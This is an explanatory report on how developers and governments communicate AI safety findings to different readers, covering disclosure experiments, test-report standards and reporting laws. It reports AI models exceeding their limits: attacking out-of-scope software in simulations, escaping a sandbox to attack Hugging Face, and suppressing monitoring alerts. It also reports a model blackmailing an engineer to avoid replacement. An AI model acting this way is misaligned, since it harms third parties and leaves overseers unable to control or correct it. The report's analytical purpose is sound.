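The table applies the first four steps to the main readers of AI risk information. The times are rough estimates for planning, and legal deadlines may be shorter.

| Reader | Decision | Facts needed | Expertise | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to demand records, investigate or restrict a release | Test conditions, number of runs, earlier incidents, what remains uncertain | Legal knowledge, with a few technical specialists | Hours in an emergency, weeks for a routine filing |
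| Operator | Whether to use a model, and what access to give it | Behaviour in similar work, what triggered it, the remedy and its cost | Strong on its own systems, weaker on AI testing | Days before a rollout, and perhaps an hour to read |
| Affected organisation | How to contain the damage and whom to tell | What the AI system touched, when, by what route, and whether it has stopped | Anything from a security team to one volunteer | Hours |
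| Rival developer | Whether its own models have the same fault | The cause and conditions, in enough detail to repeat the test | High | Days |
| Investor or insurer | Whether to invest or give cover, and at what price | Likely frequency and size of losses, and whether many customers could lose at once | Strong on finance, weaker on AI | Weeks, until a deal or renewal |
| Public | Whether to use a product, complain or press for new rules | What happened, who is exposed, what they can do | Usually none | Seconds or minutes |

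These needs conflict, so one document rarely serves all six. A rival developer needs enough detail to reproduce dangerous behaviour, but the same detail could help an attacker if it became public. An affected organisation needs to hear within hours, before anyone knows the cause, while an insurer can wait for the investigation and would be worse off with a first guess. A developer can keep one full record of the evidence and use it to write a short document for each reader, which also makes contradictions between the versions easier to spot.

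If the intended reader has no decision to make, the developer should look for somebody who does. A patient at the hospital cannot choose its billing software or inspect its machines, so a notice about stored passwords should go to the security manager, even though the records at risk are the patient's.

### Telling readers something they don't already know

A true and prominent disclosure can still be useless if it repeats what the reader already knows. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure users are told they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a statement makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

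The researchers recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person rated one of 60 policy proposals on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. They randomly assigned people to three groups that differed only in what the survey page told them.

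| Group | People | What the survey page disclosed | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 509 | Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | That the content was AI-generated, on a card before the chat and a banner during it | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent | 497 | The same, plus the position the chatbot would argue, its method and its instruction to hide its aim | 6.3 points |

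The label alone made practically no difference. In the researchers' preregistered model, its estimated effect was 0.06 points, and they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Also disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% range 4.4 to 9.3). People given this information also argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported heavier penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

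People noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. The likelier explanation is that it gave them no new information, since between 98% and 99% of every group, including the one with no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. They did not know that somebody had instructed the chatbot to change their minds, which was directly relevant to how far they should trust its arguments.

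The experiment does not show which part of the longer disclosure reduced persuasion. Reading that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose might put people on guard whatever that purpose is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested only one model, and chose issues on which earlier research had found people easy to persuade. The effect could fade once people have seen the same warning repeatedly. Less persuasion is also not necessarily a better result. If the chatbot's facts were accurate, some people may have discounted good evidence because they disliked the campaign. The longer disclosure had an effect, but in Fung and colleagues' terms, whether it was effective depends on what the regulator wanted.

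Knowing whether a speaker is an AI can be useful to a different reader. Someone who receives a phone call from a realistic voice may not know whether a person is speaking, and may be about to hand over bank details. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure by Design* that AI systems should always identify themselves when a user asks directly. In their tests, most systems often did so under ordinary conditions but much less often when playing a character, and instructions to deny being an AI could stop them almost entirely. Disclosure would tell this listener something new, whereas the participants in the persuasion experiment already knew whether they were talking to an AI.

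The same test applies to AI safety documents. A security manager already assumes statements such as "we evaluated the model for cybersecurity risks," so they resemble the AI label. She does not know that the model looks for passwords when it is blocked, so including that would give her new information.

### How much the format matters

The best-known evidence on format comes from medicine. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch designed the drug facts box, a short table that compares what happened to people who took a drug with what happened to similar people who did not. In two randomised trials published in 2009, they showed American adults real drug advertisements with either the usual small print or a facts box in its place. In the trial of drugs for preventing heart disease, 72% of people with the box correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% without it. In the trial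 of two heartburn drugs, 68% with the box chose the more effective one, compared with 31% without it.

These differences are very large, but the small print of a drug advertisement is a weak comparison. The box changed the content as well as the layout, since it gave the size of the benefit in numbers, which such small print tends to leave out. The participants also only answered questions about the drugs and did not take them. The trials are good evidence that a short table of the right numbers can help lay people understand a trade-off. They are weaker evidence that rearranging the same numbers would help, or that a specialist would benefit as much.

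Two features of the box carry over to AI. It compares outcomes with and without a treatment, and a developer could likewise compare a model's behaviour with and without a safeguard. It also gives absolute numbers, which matter because a safeguard that "cuts dangerous behaviour by 90%" might reduce it from 50 runs in 100 to 5, or from 10 runs in 10,000 to 1. An operator could reasonably treat these as different problems.

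### What an expert needs from a test report

Experts can handle more detail than a facts box holds, but only if the developer reports it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and includes example answers. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write their reports, and outsiders can use it to judge those reports. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because existing reports often lacked the information that third parties would need to vouch for a test's quality.

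The categories are based on the questions a sceptical specialist would ask. The table applies them to one test in the GPT-6 Astra card, in which the model had to find faults in virology experiments.

| Category | Why a reader needs it | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | A high score matters only if the skill could help someone cause harm. | OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. |
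| Construction and scoring | Easy questions or lenient marking can inflate a score. | Virologists wrote and reviewed 322 questions. An answer earned credit only if it picked out every true statement and no false one. |
| Elicitation, meaning how testers drew out the model's ability | A model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. | OpenAI gives a second score that counts refusals as correct answers. |
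| Model performance | The reader needs the result itself and a sense of its margin of error. | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. |
| Human baseline | A score of 56% could be poor or excellent. | 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. |
| Interpretation | The reader needs to know which score would have worried the developer. | The warning threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. |

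With 322 questions, chance alone would move the score by about five points either way, so the model is clearly above the threshold. A reader given only the 55.8% score could not have worked that out.

Elicitation mattered in another of OpenAI's tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, well below the warning threshold of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. The 63% shows how the model behaves with its training to refuse, not how much it knows. The 90% is a cautious upper limit on its knowledge, since it would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. An official worried about people who get around the refusals needs the 90% figure.

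*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on three leading models from the spring of 2025 with the STREAM standard. Those reports came out before the standard, so the comparison is a baseline for judging later reports, not a test of compliance. Even a perfect score would not show that a test was relevant, because a checklist of a report's contents rewards complete reporting of an irrelevant test. STREAM's first version also covers only question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, although most of its criteria apply equally well to tests of what a model does when working on its own.

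### One test result for four readers

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people build into their own. AISI gave the model difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra could reach, so it touched no real system.

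Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one. OpenAI's classifiers for blocking such activity were off. OpenAI's system card, published almost four weeks before the article, gives other figures from AISI's evaluation.

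| Account | Condition | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, 29 September | Main result | 29.2% of runs, with no number of runs |
| OpenAI, 3 September | Instructions did not mention internet access | 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) |
| OpenAI, 3 September | Instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |

Neither account explains why 29.2% is so much higher than 12.0%. The later figure may come from new runs, a different version of the exercise or a different rule for counting an attack. Anyone rewriting the result should report both figures separately rather than average them or choose the more striking one.

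The missing number of runs also matters. A rate of 29.2% could mean 14 runs out of 48, with a 95% range of about 18% to 43%, or 140 out of 480, with a range of about 25% to 33%. Help Net Security describes the model's attacks as occasional after AISI had told it that only the listed local systems were in scope, but a hurried reader of the news headline could easily conclude that the model disobeyed an explicit ban in 29.2% of runs.

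The system card has the opposite problem. None of the seven points in its overview mentions AISI's finding, and one says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based that claim on its own tests, which differ from AISI's, so the two results could both be correct. But a reader who stopped after the overview would not know that they seem to conflict.

The first version is for an official who must decide whether to ask for more evidence before OpenAI gives more people access.

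In simulated security exercises with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card reports different figures: 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access and 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out. We suggest asking AISI and OpenAI which runs, model version and counting rule each figure is based on. The model often suspected that it was in a simulation, and nobody yet knows how much this affected its behaviour.

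The official needs to know about the disagreement between the figures because she has the power to resolve it. She also needs to know that the model may attack only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, in which case she could infer little from the rates about attacks on real targets. But OpenAI's card notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

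An IT manager who is deciding what access to give the model needs less about the test and more about the remedy.

> In simulated tests without its usual cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside software that was not part of its task. Clearer instructions to stay off the internet reduced these attacks from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. We recommend blocking any internet access the model does not need before connecting it, and having a person approve requests to go beyond the task.

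The numbers of runs are worth including here because they help the manager compare two things he can do. Two cases in 500 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%, so he should not rely on the instruction alone. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when its reasoning identified the reply as automatic. The advice about approval is based on this behavior. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol can be left out unless he is choosing between the two models.

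The third reader maintains a small open-source project, the kind of software the model attacked in the simulation. She may never have used an OpenAI product.

> In simulated tests, an AI model invented identities, won developers' trust with useful contributions and then tried to add harmful code to their projects. The tests did not reach any real projects, but AI models have attacked real ones in recent incidents. It is safer to have someone you know review code from new contributors, and not to let unfamiliar accounts talk you out of a security finding.

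This version omits the percentages because they measure how often the model attacked during an exercise, and the maintainer cannot turn them into a chance that it will attack her. She does need the second sentence, since she might otherwise dismiss the result as a laboratory curiosity. According to OpenAI's card, the evaluation is based on recent cases involving real open-source projects. During a routine AISI cyber test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, behaviour that AISI called "possible, sustained, and new". If a model had reached the maintainer's project, she would need a different message, with the time, the account and the files involved.

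The last version is for a member of the public who has heard about the result and wants to know how worried to be.

> Government testers found that a new OpenAI model attacked software outside its task in as many as three in ten simulated runs, depending on its instructions. The tests touched no real systems, and OpenAI's usual protections were off. The results show that the model can behave this way, but not how often it would in normal use.

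The mention that protections were switched off has to stay in, because most people will use the model with them on. "As many as" and "depending on" replace the three rows in the table. The exact percentages would suggest more precision than the evidence has, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would mean nothing to readers who do not know the models' names.

Each version leaves out something another reader needs, so all four should link to the same full account. Writers should also check that no version is misleading on its own, since most readers will see only one.

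### A government version for operators

British authorities did similar rewriting in December 2026. AISI had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's technical report listed many caveats, including that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a router fault had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

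The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, published a companion post for the people who run real networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, advised them to take services off the internet if they did not need to be there, deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and disconnect old systems that they could not patch or monitor. He also cautioned them that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

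Haigh's post keeps the caveats that affect an operator's decision and turns the finding into work an operator can do. He acknowledged that none of the advice was new. The new information was how urgently organisations needed to follow it, and a security manager would need this to move the work ahead of other projects. But seven improvements are a lot for a small organisation, and one with a single technician would also need to know which to do first.

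## Publishing safety information and getting it interpreted for the public

Haigh could write for people who run networks because he knew who they were. A developer that posts a document on its website cannot know who will read it, and most people who learn its contents will hear about them from someone else, such as a reporter or a campaign group. What the public knows therefore depends on what developers publish and who reads it closely enough to explain it.

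### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in effect since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its publication requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

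| Document | Who must publish it | What it must contain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and risks from internal use | Always online, with a review at least once a year |
| Notice of changes | Large frontier developers | The new framework and a justification | Within 30 days of a material change |
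| Transparency report, basic part | All frontier developers | A way to contact the developer, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | By the model's release |
| Transparency report, risk part | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps under the framework | By the model's release |

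Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A stolen password at one hospital group would almost certainly not qualify, so the security manager is unlikely to learn about it from a compulsory summary.

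SB 53 lets each developer decide, in its own framework, which tests to run and what score is too dangerous. The developer must then follow that framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the state attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, so a campaign group that spots a breach has to persuade the attorney general to act.

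The compulsory risk summaries could probably fit on two or three pages. Much of the detail that specialists can use in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, such as the number of test runs and the scores of human experts, goes beyond what the law clearly requires. Developers publish that detail largely by choice. They also send confidential risk summaries and incident reports to California.

### Finding the main risk in a system card

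OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, an internal scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. The scheme has no rating for loss of control, meaning an AI system slipping out of human control, according to a watchdog cited in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Readers worried about loss of control therefore have to piece an answer together from the overview, the sentence about credentials and AISI's results, while those worried about cyberattacks can look for a single rating.

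Length makes safety reports harder to interpret. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages, which would take nearly three hours to read at 350 words a page and 250 words a minute. In one staged test, the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. The opening summary mentioned a new assessment of the model's alignment but left out this result, the most striking in the assessment. Journalists found it on the day of release and put it in their headlines, but many people who read those headlines probably never learned that Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options.

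### Why silence doesn't give bad news away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect nearly complete voluntary disclosure. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove their quality will do so, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be 90, 60 or 30. The developer knows the score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The developer wants customers to think as highly of the model as possible.

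1. If every developer stays silent, customers expect the average, which is 60. A developer with a 90 gains 30 points by publishing.
2. Customers now know that a silent developer has a 60 or a 30, so they expect 45. A developer with a 60 gains 15 points by publishing.
3. Only developers with a 30 are still silent. Customers work this out, so silence no longer hides anything.

The argument holds only if publishing is free, customers know that the developer has a score to hide, and they draw the right conclusion. The next table relaxes these conditions one at a time.

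| Condition | What customers expect, on average, from a silent developer | Who stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 30 | Only developers with a 30, who gain nothing by it |
| Publishing costs 20 points, for instance by helping rivals | 45 | Developers with a 60 or a 30 |
| Half of customers always assume that silence means an average model | 45 | Developers with a 30 |
| Half of developers never ran the test, and customers can't tell which | 52.5 | Developers with a 30, and those with no score |

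In the last row, a developer with a score of 30 still gains 22.5 points by hiding it, even though customers reason perfectly. This is probably the most relevant case for AI, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people draw the right conclusion when someone withholds information. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then had to guess it. The first player could not lie and earned more when the guess was higher, while the second earned more when the guess was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. When a number was hidden, guessers tended to guess too high, so the first player could earn more by hiding a low number. Guessers were more accurate when the researchers told them the true number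 after every round.

A laboratory game with small payments cannot show how a hospital or an insurer would judge an AI company. But the game was easier than real life in one respect, because the guessers always knew a number existed. Readers of a system card may not know that a test is missing, and they seldom find out later what it would have shown.

### Counting what developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and the model's use after release. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

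| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. Some of the 18-point fall since 2024 reflects a harder test and a different set of companies, because the researchers introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

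The index measures what companies publish, not whether anyone uses it. IBM's score of 95 does not show that any customer made a better decision, or that IBM's model is safer than one that scored 14. Shen and colleagues, who include two of the index's researchers, write that the intended effect of its individual data indicators is unclear. A company could gain points by describing its datasets in detail that nobody needs. The index is more useful for finding subjects that almost every company omits, which are hard to notice from a single system card.

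### How intermediaries create pressure

Outside evaluators such as AISI can add facts that the developer did not have or did not publish, while other intermediaries mostly work with what is already public. But evaluators usually depend on the developer for access to unreleased models. Whether their reviews are independent enough to rely on is a separate question.

Scorecards reduce safety information to a grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers, and in its December 2025 edition no company did better than a C+. The *OpenAI Report Card* judges one company against a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. It finds that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation met a requirement to appoint another director who was not on the for-profit company's board, but that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are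 now independent in this way. Readers can check that count, but the website's suggestion that OpenAI timed the appointment for publicity is a judgement. A reader who sees only the grade cannot separate the checkable facts from the judgements.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has used developers' documents to accuse them of breaking the law. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project alleged that, at this rating, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against behaviour such as the model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had apparently not put them in place, which would violate SB 53.

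OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said a model needed the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the model's system card had clarified it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

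Outsiders can argue about the wording because OpenAI had to publish it, but they can't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, since OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The case also exposes a weakness in SB 53, because developers who write the rules that bind them can comply more easily if those rules are vague.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have become public since.

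The Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini reports that the system cards for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, did not mention the tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and described the new framework as an account of how its existing practices fit legal requirements. The missing tiers do not show that the models were dangerous, but a published framework lets readers notice when a company leaves out information it promised to publish.

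A real attack seems to have prompted officials to do more than either complaint did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Several states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. Their letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), links to coverage by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, so the officials were relying at least partly on journalists. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

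California opened a formal investigation in September and demanded more information from OpenAI around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited anyone with information about such incidents to report it. The state sued on 16 November.

The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. This is far below SB 53's maximum, but the state also wants OpenAI to change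 its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

California argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control of its tests. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published about the attack. No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them, and the outcome will affect how much developers risk by making public assurances about safety.

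### People who use chatbots

Most people have never heard of a frontier AI framework. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 American users, held between August and October 2025, about how they chose AI products and what they wanted to know about security and privacy. The researchers did not mention security or privacy when recruiting, and they began by asking in general terms what had influenced people's choices.

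Popularity mattered to 14 of the 21 users, and ten of them took it as a sign of better protection. One thought ChatGPT was so big that any problem would affect everyone else too. Seven raised security or privacy without prompting, but ten said the information they needed was not available or usable when they were choosing. These users were relying on popularity as a substitute for safety information. It is a poor substitute because a popular product can have the same fault for all its users.

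Fifteen people had looked at official documents, but 13 only skimmed them and the other two asked an AI tool for a summary. One felt slightly reassured by a privacy policy, though she soon got bored with it and did not fully understand it. Eight doubted what the companies told them. Information from other sources sometimes changed what people did. One person used ChatGPT less and stopped signing in after learning that users' conversations had appeared in Google searches.

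People generally wanted a short summary before choosing a product, and more detail and finer control afterwards. Four people asked for independent evaluations, and one of them imagined a website with audits of every company and a chart comparing them. People who doubt a company's privacy policy are unlikely to trust a shorter version of it, so a simple label would probably help most if someone other than the company vouched for it.

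The sample was small and mostly daily users, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common these views are. The interviews were also about personal data, which people can protect by sharing less, whereas a user who reads that a model might help someone make a weapon has no similar way to reduce the risk.

### Investors

Investors have more money at stake and a legal right to information from public companies. In the United States, a public company must file a short report called an 8-K within four business days of certain events. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require one. Others require one only if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important.

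The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) collected 7,856 such filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together accounted for less than 1% of the filings. Companies most often used a voluntary catch-all category, which suggests they were unsure where AI events belonged.

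*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of the filings were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. This fits the argument that companies stay silent about AI problems, but it doesn't prove that they hid anything, because companies routinely use 8-Ks to announce deals and nobody knows how many material AI failures there were to report. Annual reports mention AI risks more often. An analysis that Strauss and colleagues cite found such risks in 56% of Fortune 500 companies' annual reports, though often in standard phrases that would suit almost any business.

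Strauss and colleagues want a dedicated 8-K item for AI incidents, like the one introduced for cyberattacks in 2023, and a regular section on AI in annual reports. The mine-safety rule suggests this could work, since investors reacted to its disclosures even though the records were already public. But OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the paper came out, so disclosure rules for public companies did not apply to them. Public companies could also leave out incidents that aren't material to investors. For example, an AI agent that damages a volunteer's open-source project may cost the agent's developer almost nothing.

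### When to withhold information

Some information is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's refusals could help someone do the same, and a description of an unrepaired fault in a monitoring system could help an attacker. Developers also have commercial secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes the company's claim that the law is unconstitutional. The argument for secrecy is more convincing for lists of data sources than for safety results, because rivals could learn little about how to build a model from the share of runs in which it stole a password.

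Developers have another reason to say less, which they are less likely to mention: their reports can be used against them in court. California's complaint against OpenAI cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that a less candid report would have been safer for OpenAI.

A developer with a good reason to withhold something has three main options.

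| Option | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | One detail is dangerous and the rest is useful | The developer decides what to remove |
| Summary | Most of the detail would not change the reader's decision | Readers cannot see what is missing |
| Delay | The danger will pass, for instance once an engineer repairs a fault | The information may arrive after the reader has decided |

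SB 53 lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It does not list avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit as a reason to redact. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

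Unlike a summary, a redacted document lets readers see that a result has been left out and ask about it, which removes the weakness in the last row of the silence table. Readers still can't tell whether the redaction was necessary, so somebody with access to the original would have to check.

In the virology test from the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, a developer could withhold the questions and still publish the number of questions, the model's score, the experts' score and the warning threshold. For a fault that is still under repair, a useful notice might read:

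> We have removed two paragraphs about a fault in the system that monitors our AI agents, because publishing them now could help someone avoid detection. The fault affects agents with internet access. Until we repair it, customers should have a person approve any action outside their own network. We will publish the missing paragraphs by 1 March, or explain why we cannot.

Operators can learn from the notice what to do, but not how the fault works. A journalist or watchdog can use the date to check on the developer if it later stops communicating.

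## Reporting to regulators: what must be told, to whom and how fast

Developers can give regulators information that they have good reason to keep out of public documents, so several laws require them to report certain events directly to a government, usually in confidence. These events are called "serious incidents" under EU law and "critical safety incidents" under California law, and the two definitions differ.

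As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The table compares the European and American rules and marks which are voluntary.

| Rule | Event covered | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty | In force |
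|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Officials may share information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
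| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same harms, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | The AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | None of its own | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (law) | Injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass reports to other parts of government | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
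| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (laws) | The same as California | A state agency; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Illinois limits the sharing of assessments of internal use | None before 2027; in New York, then $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Start of 2027 |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | AI agents breaking out of their operator's controls, and near misses | Two federal agencies, NIST and the NSA | None | Developers should tell the public early where appropriate | None | October 2026 |

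The EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer still investigating at the deadline should report what it knows and record what is still unknown. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to December 2027.

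SB 53's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, including those too small for most of its publication requirements. A report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports. Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section in full.

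US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model, as CNA explains. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents material to investors, and every state requires companies to give notice of certain leaks of personal data. An AI agent could break into another company's systems without triggering either rule.

### The Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. By 26 May, the models had found a way onto the internet. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, a team at OpenAI noticed, but the tests continued.

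Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face using faults in the company's systems and login details they had found online. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.

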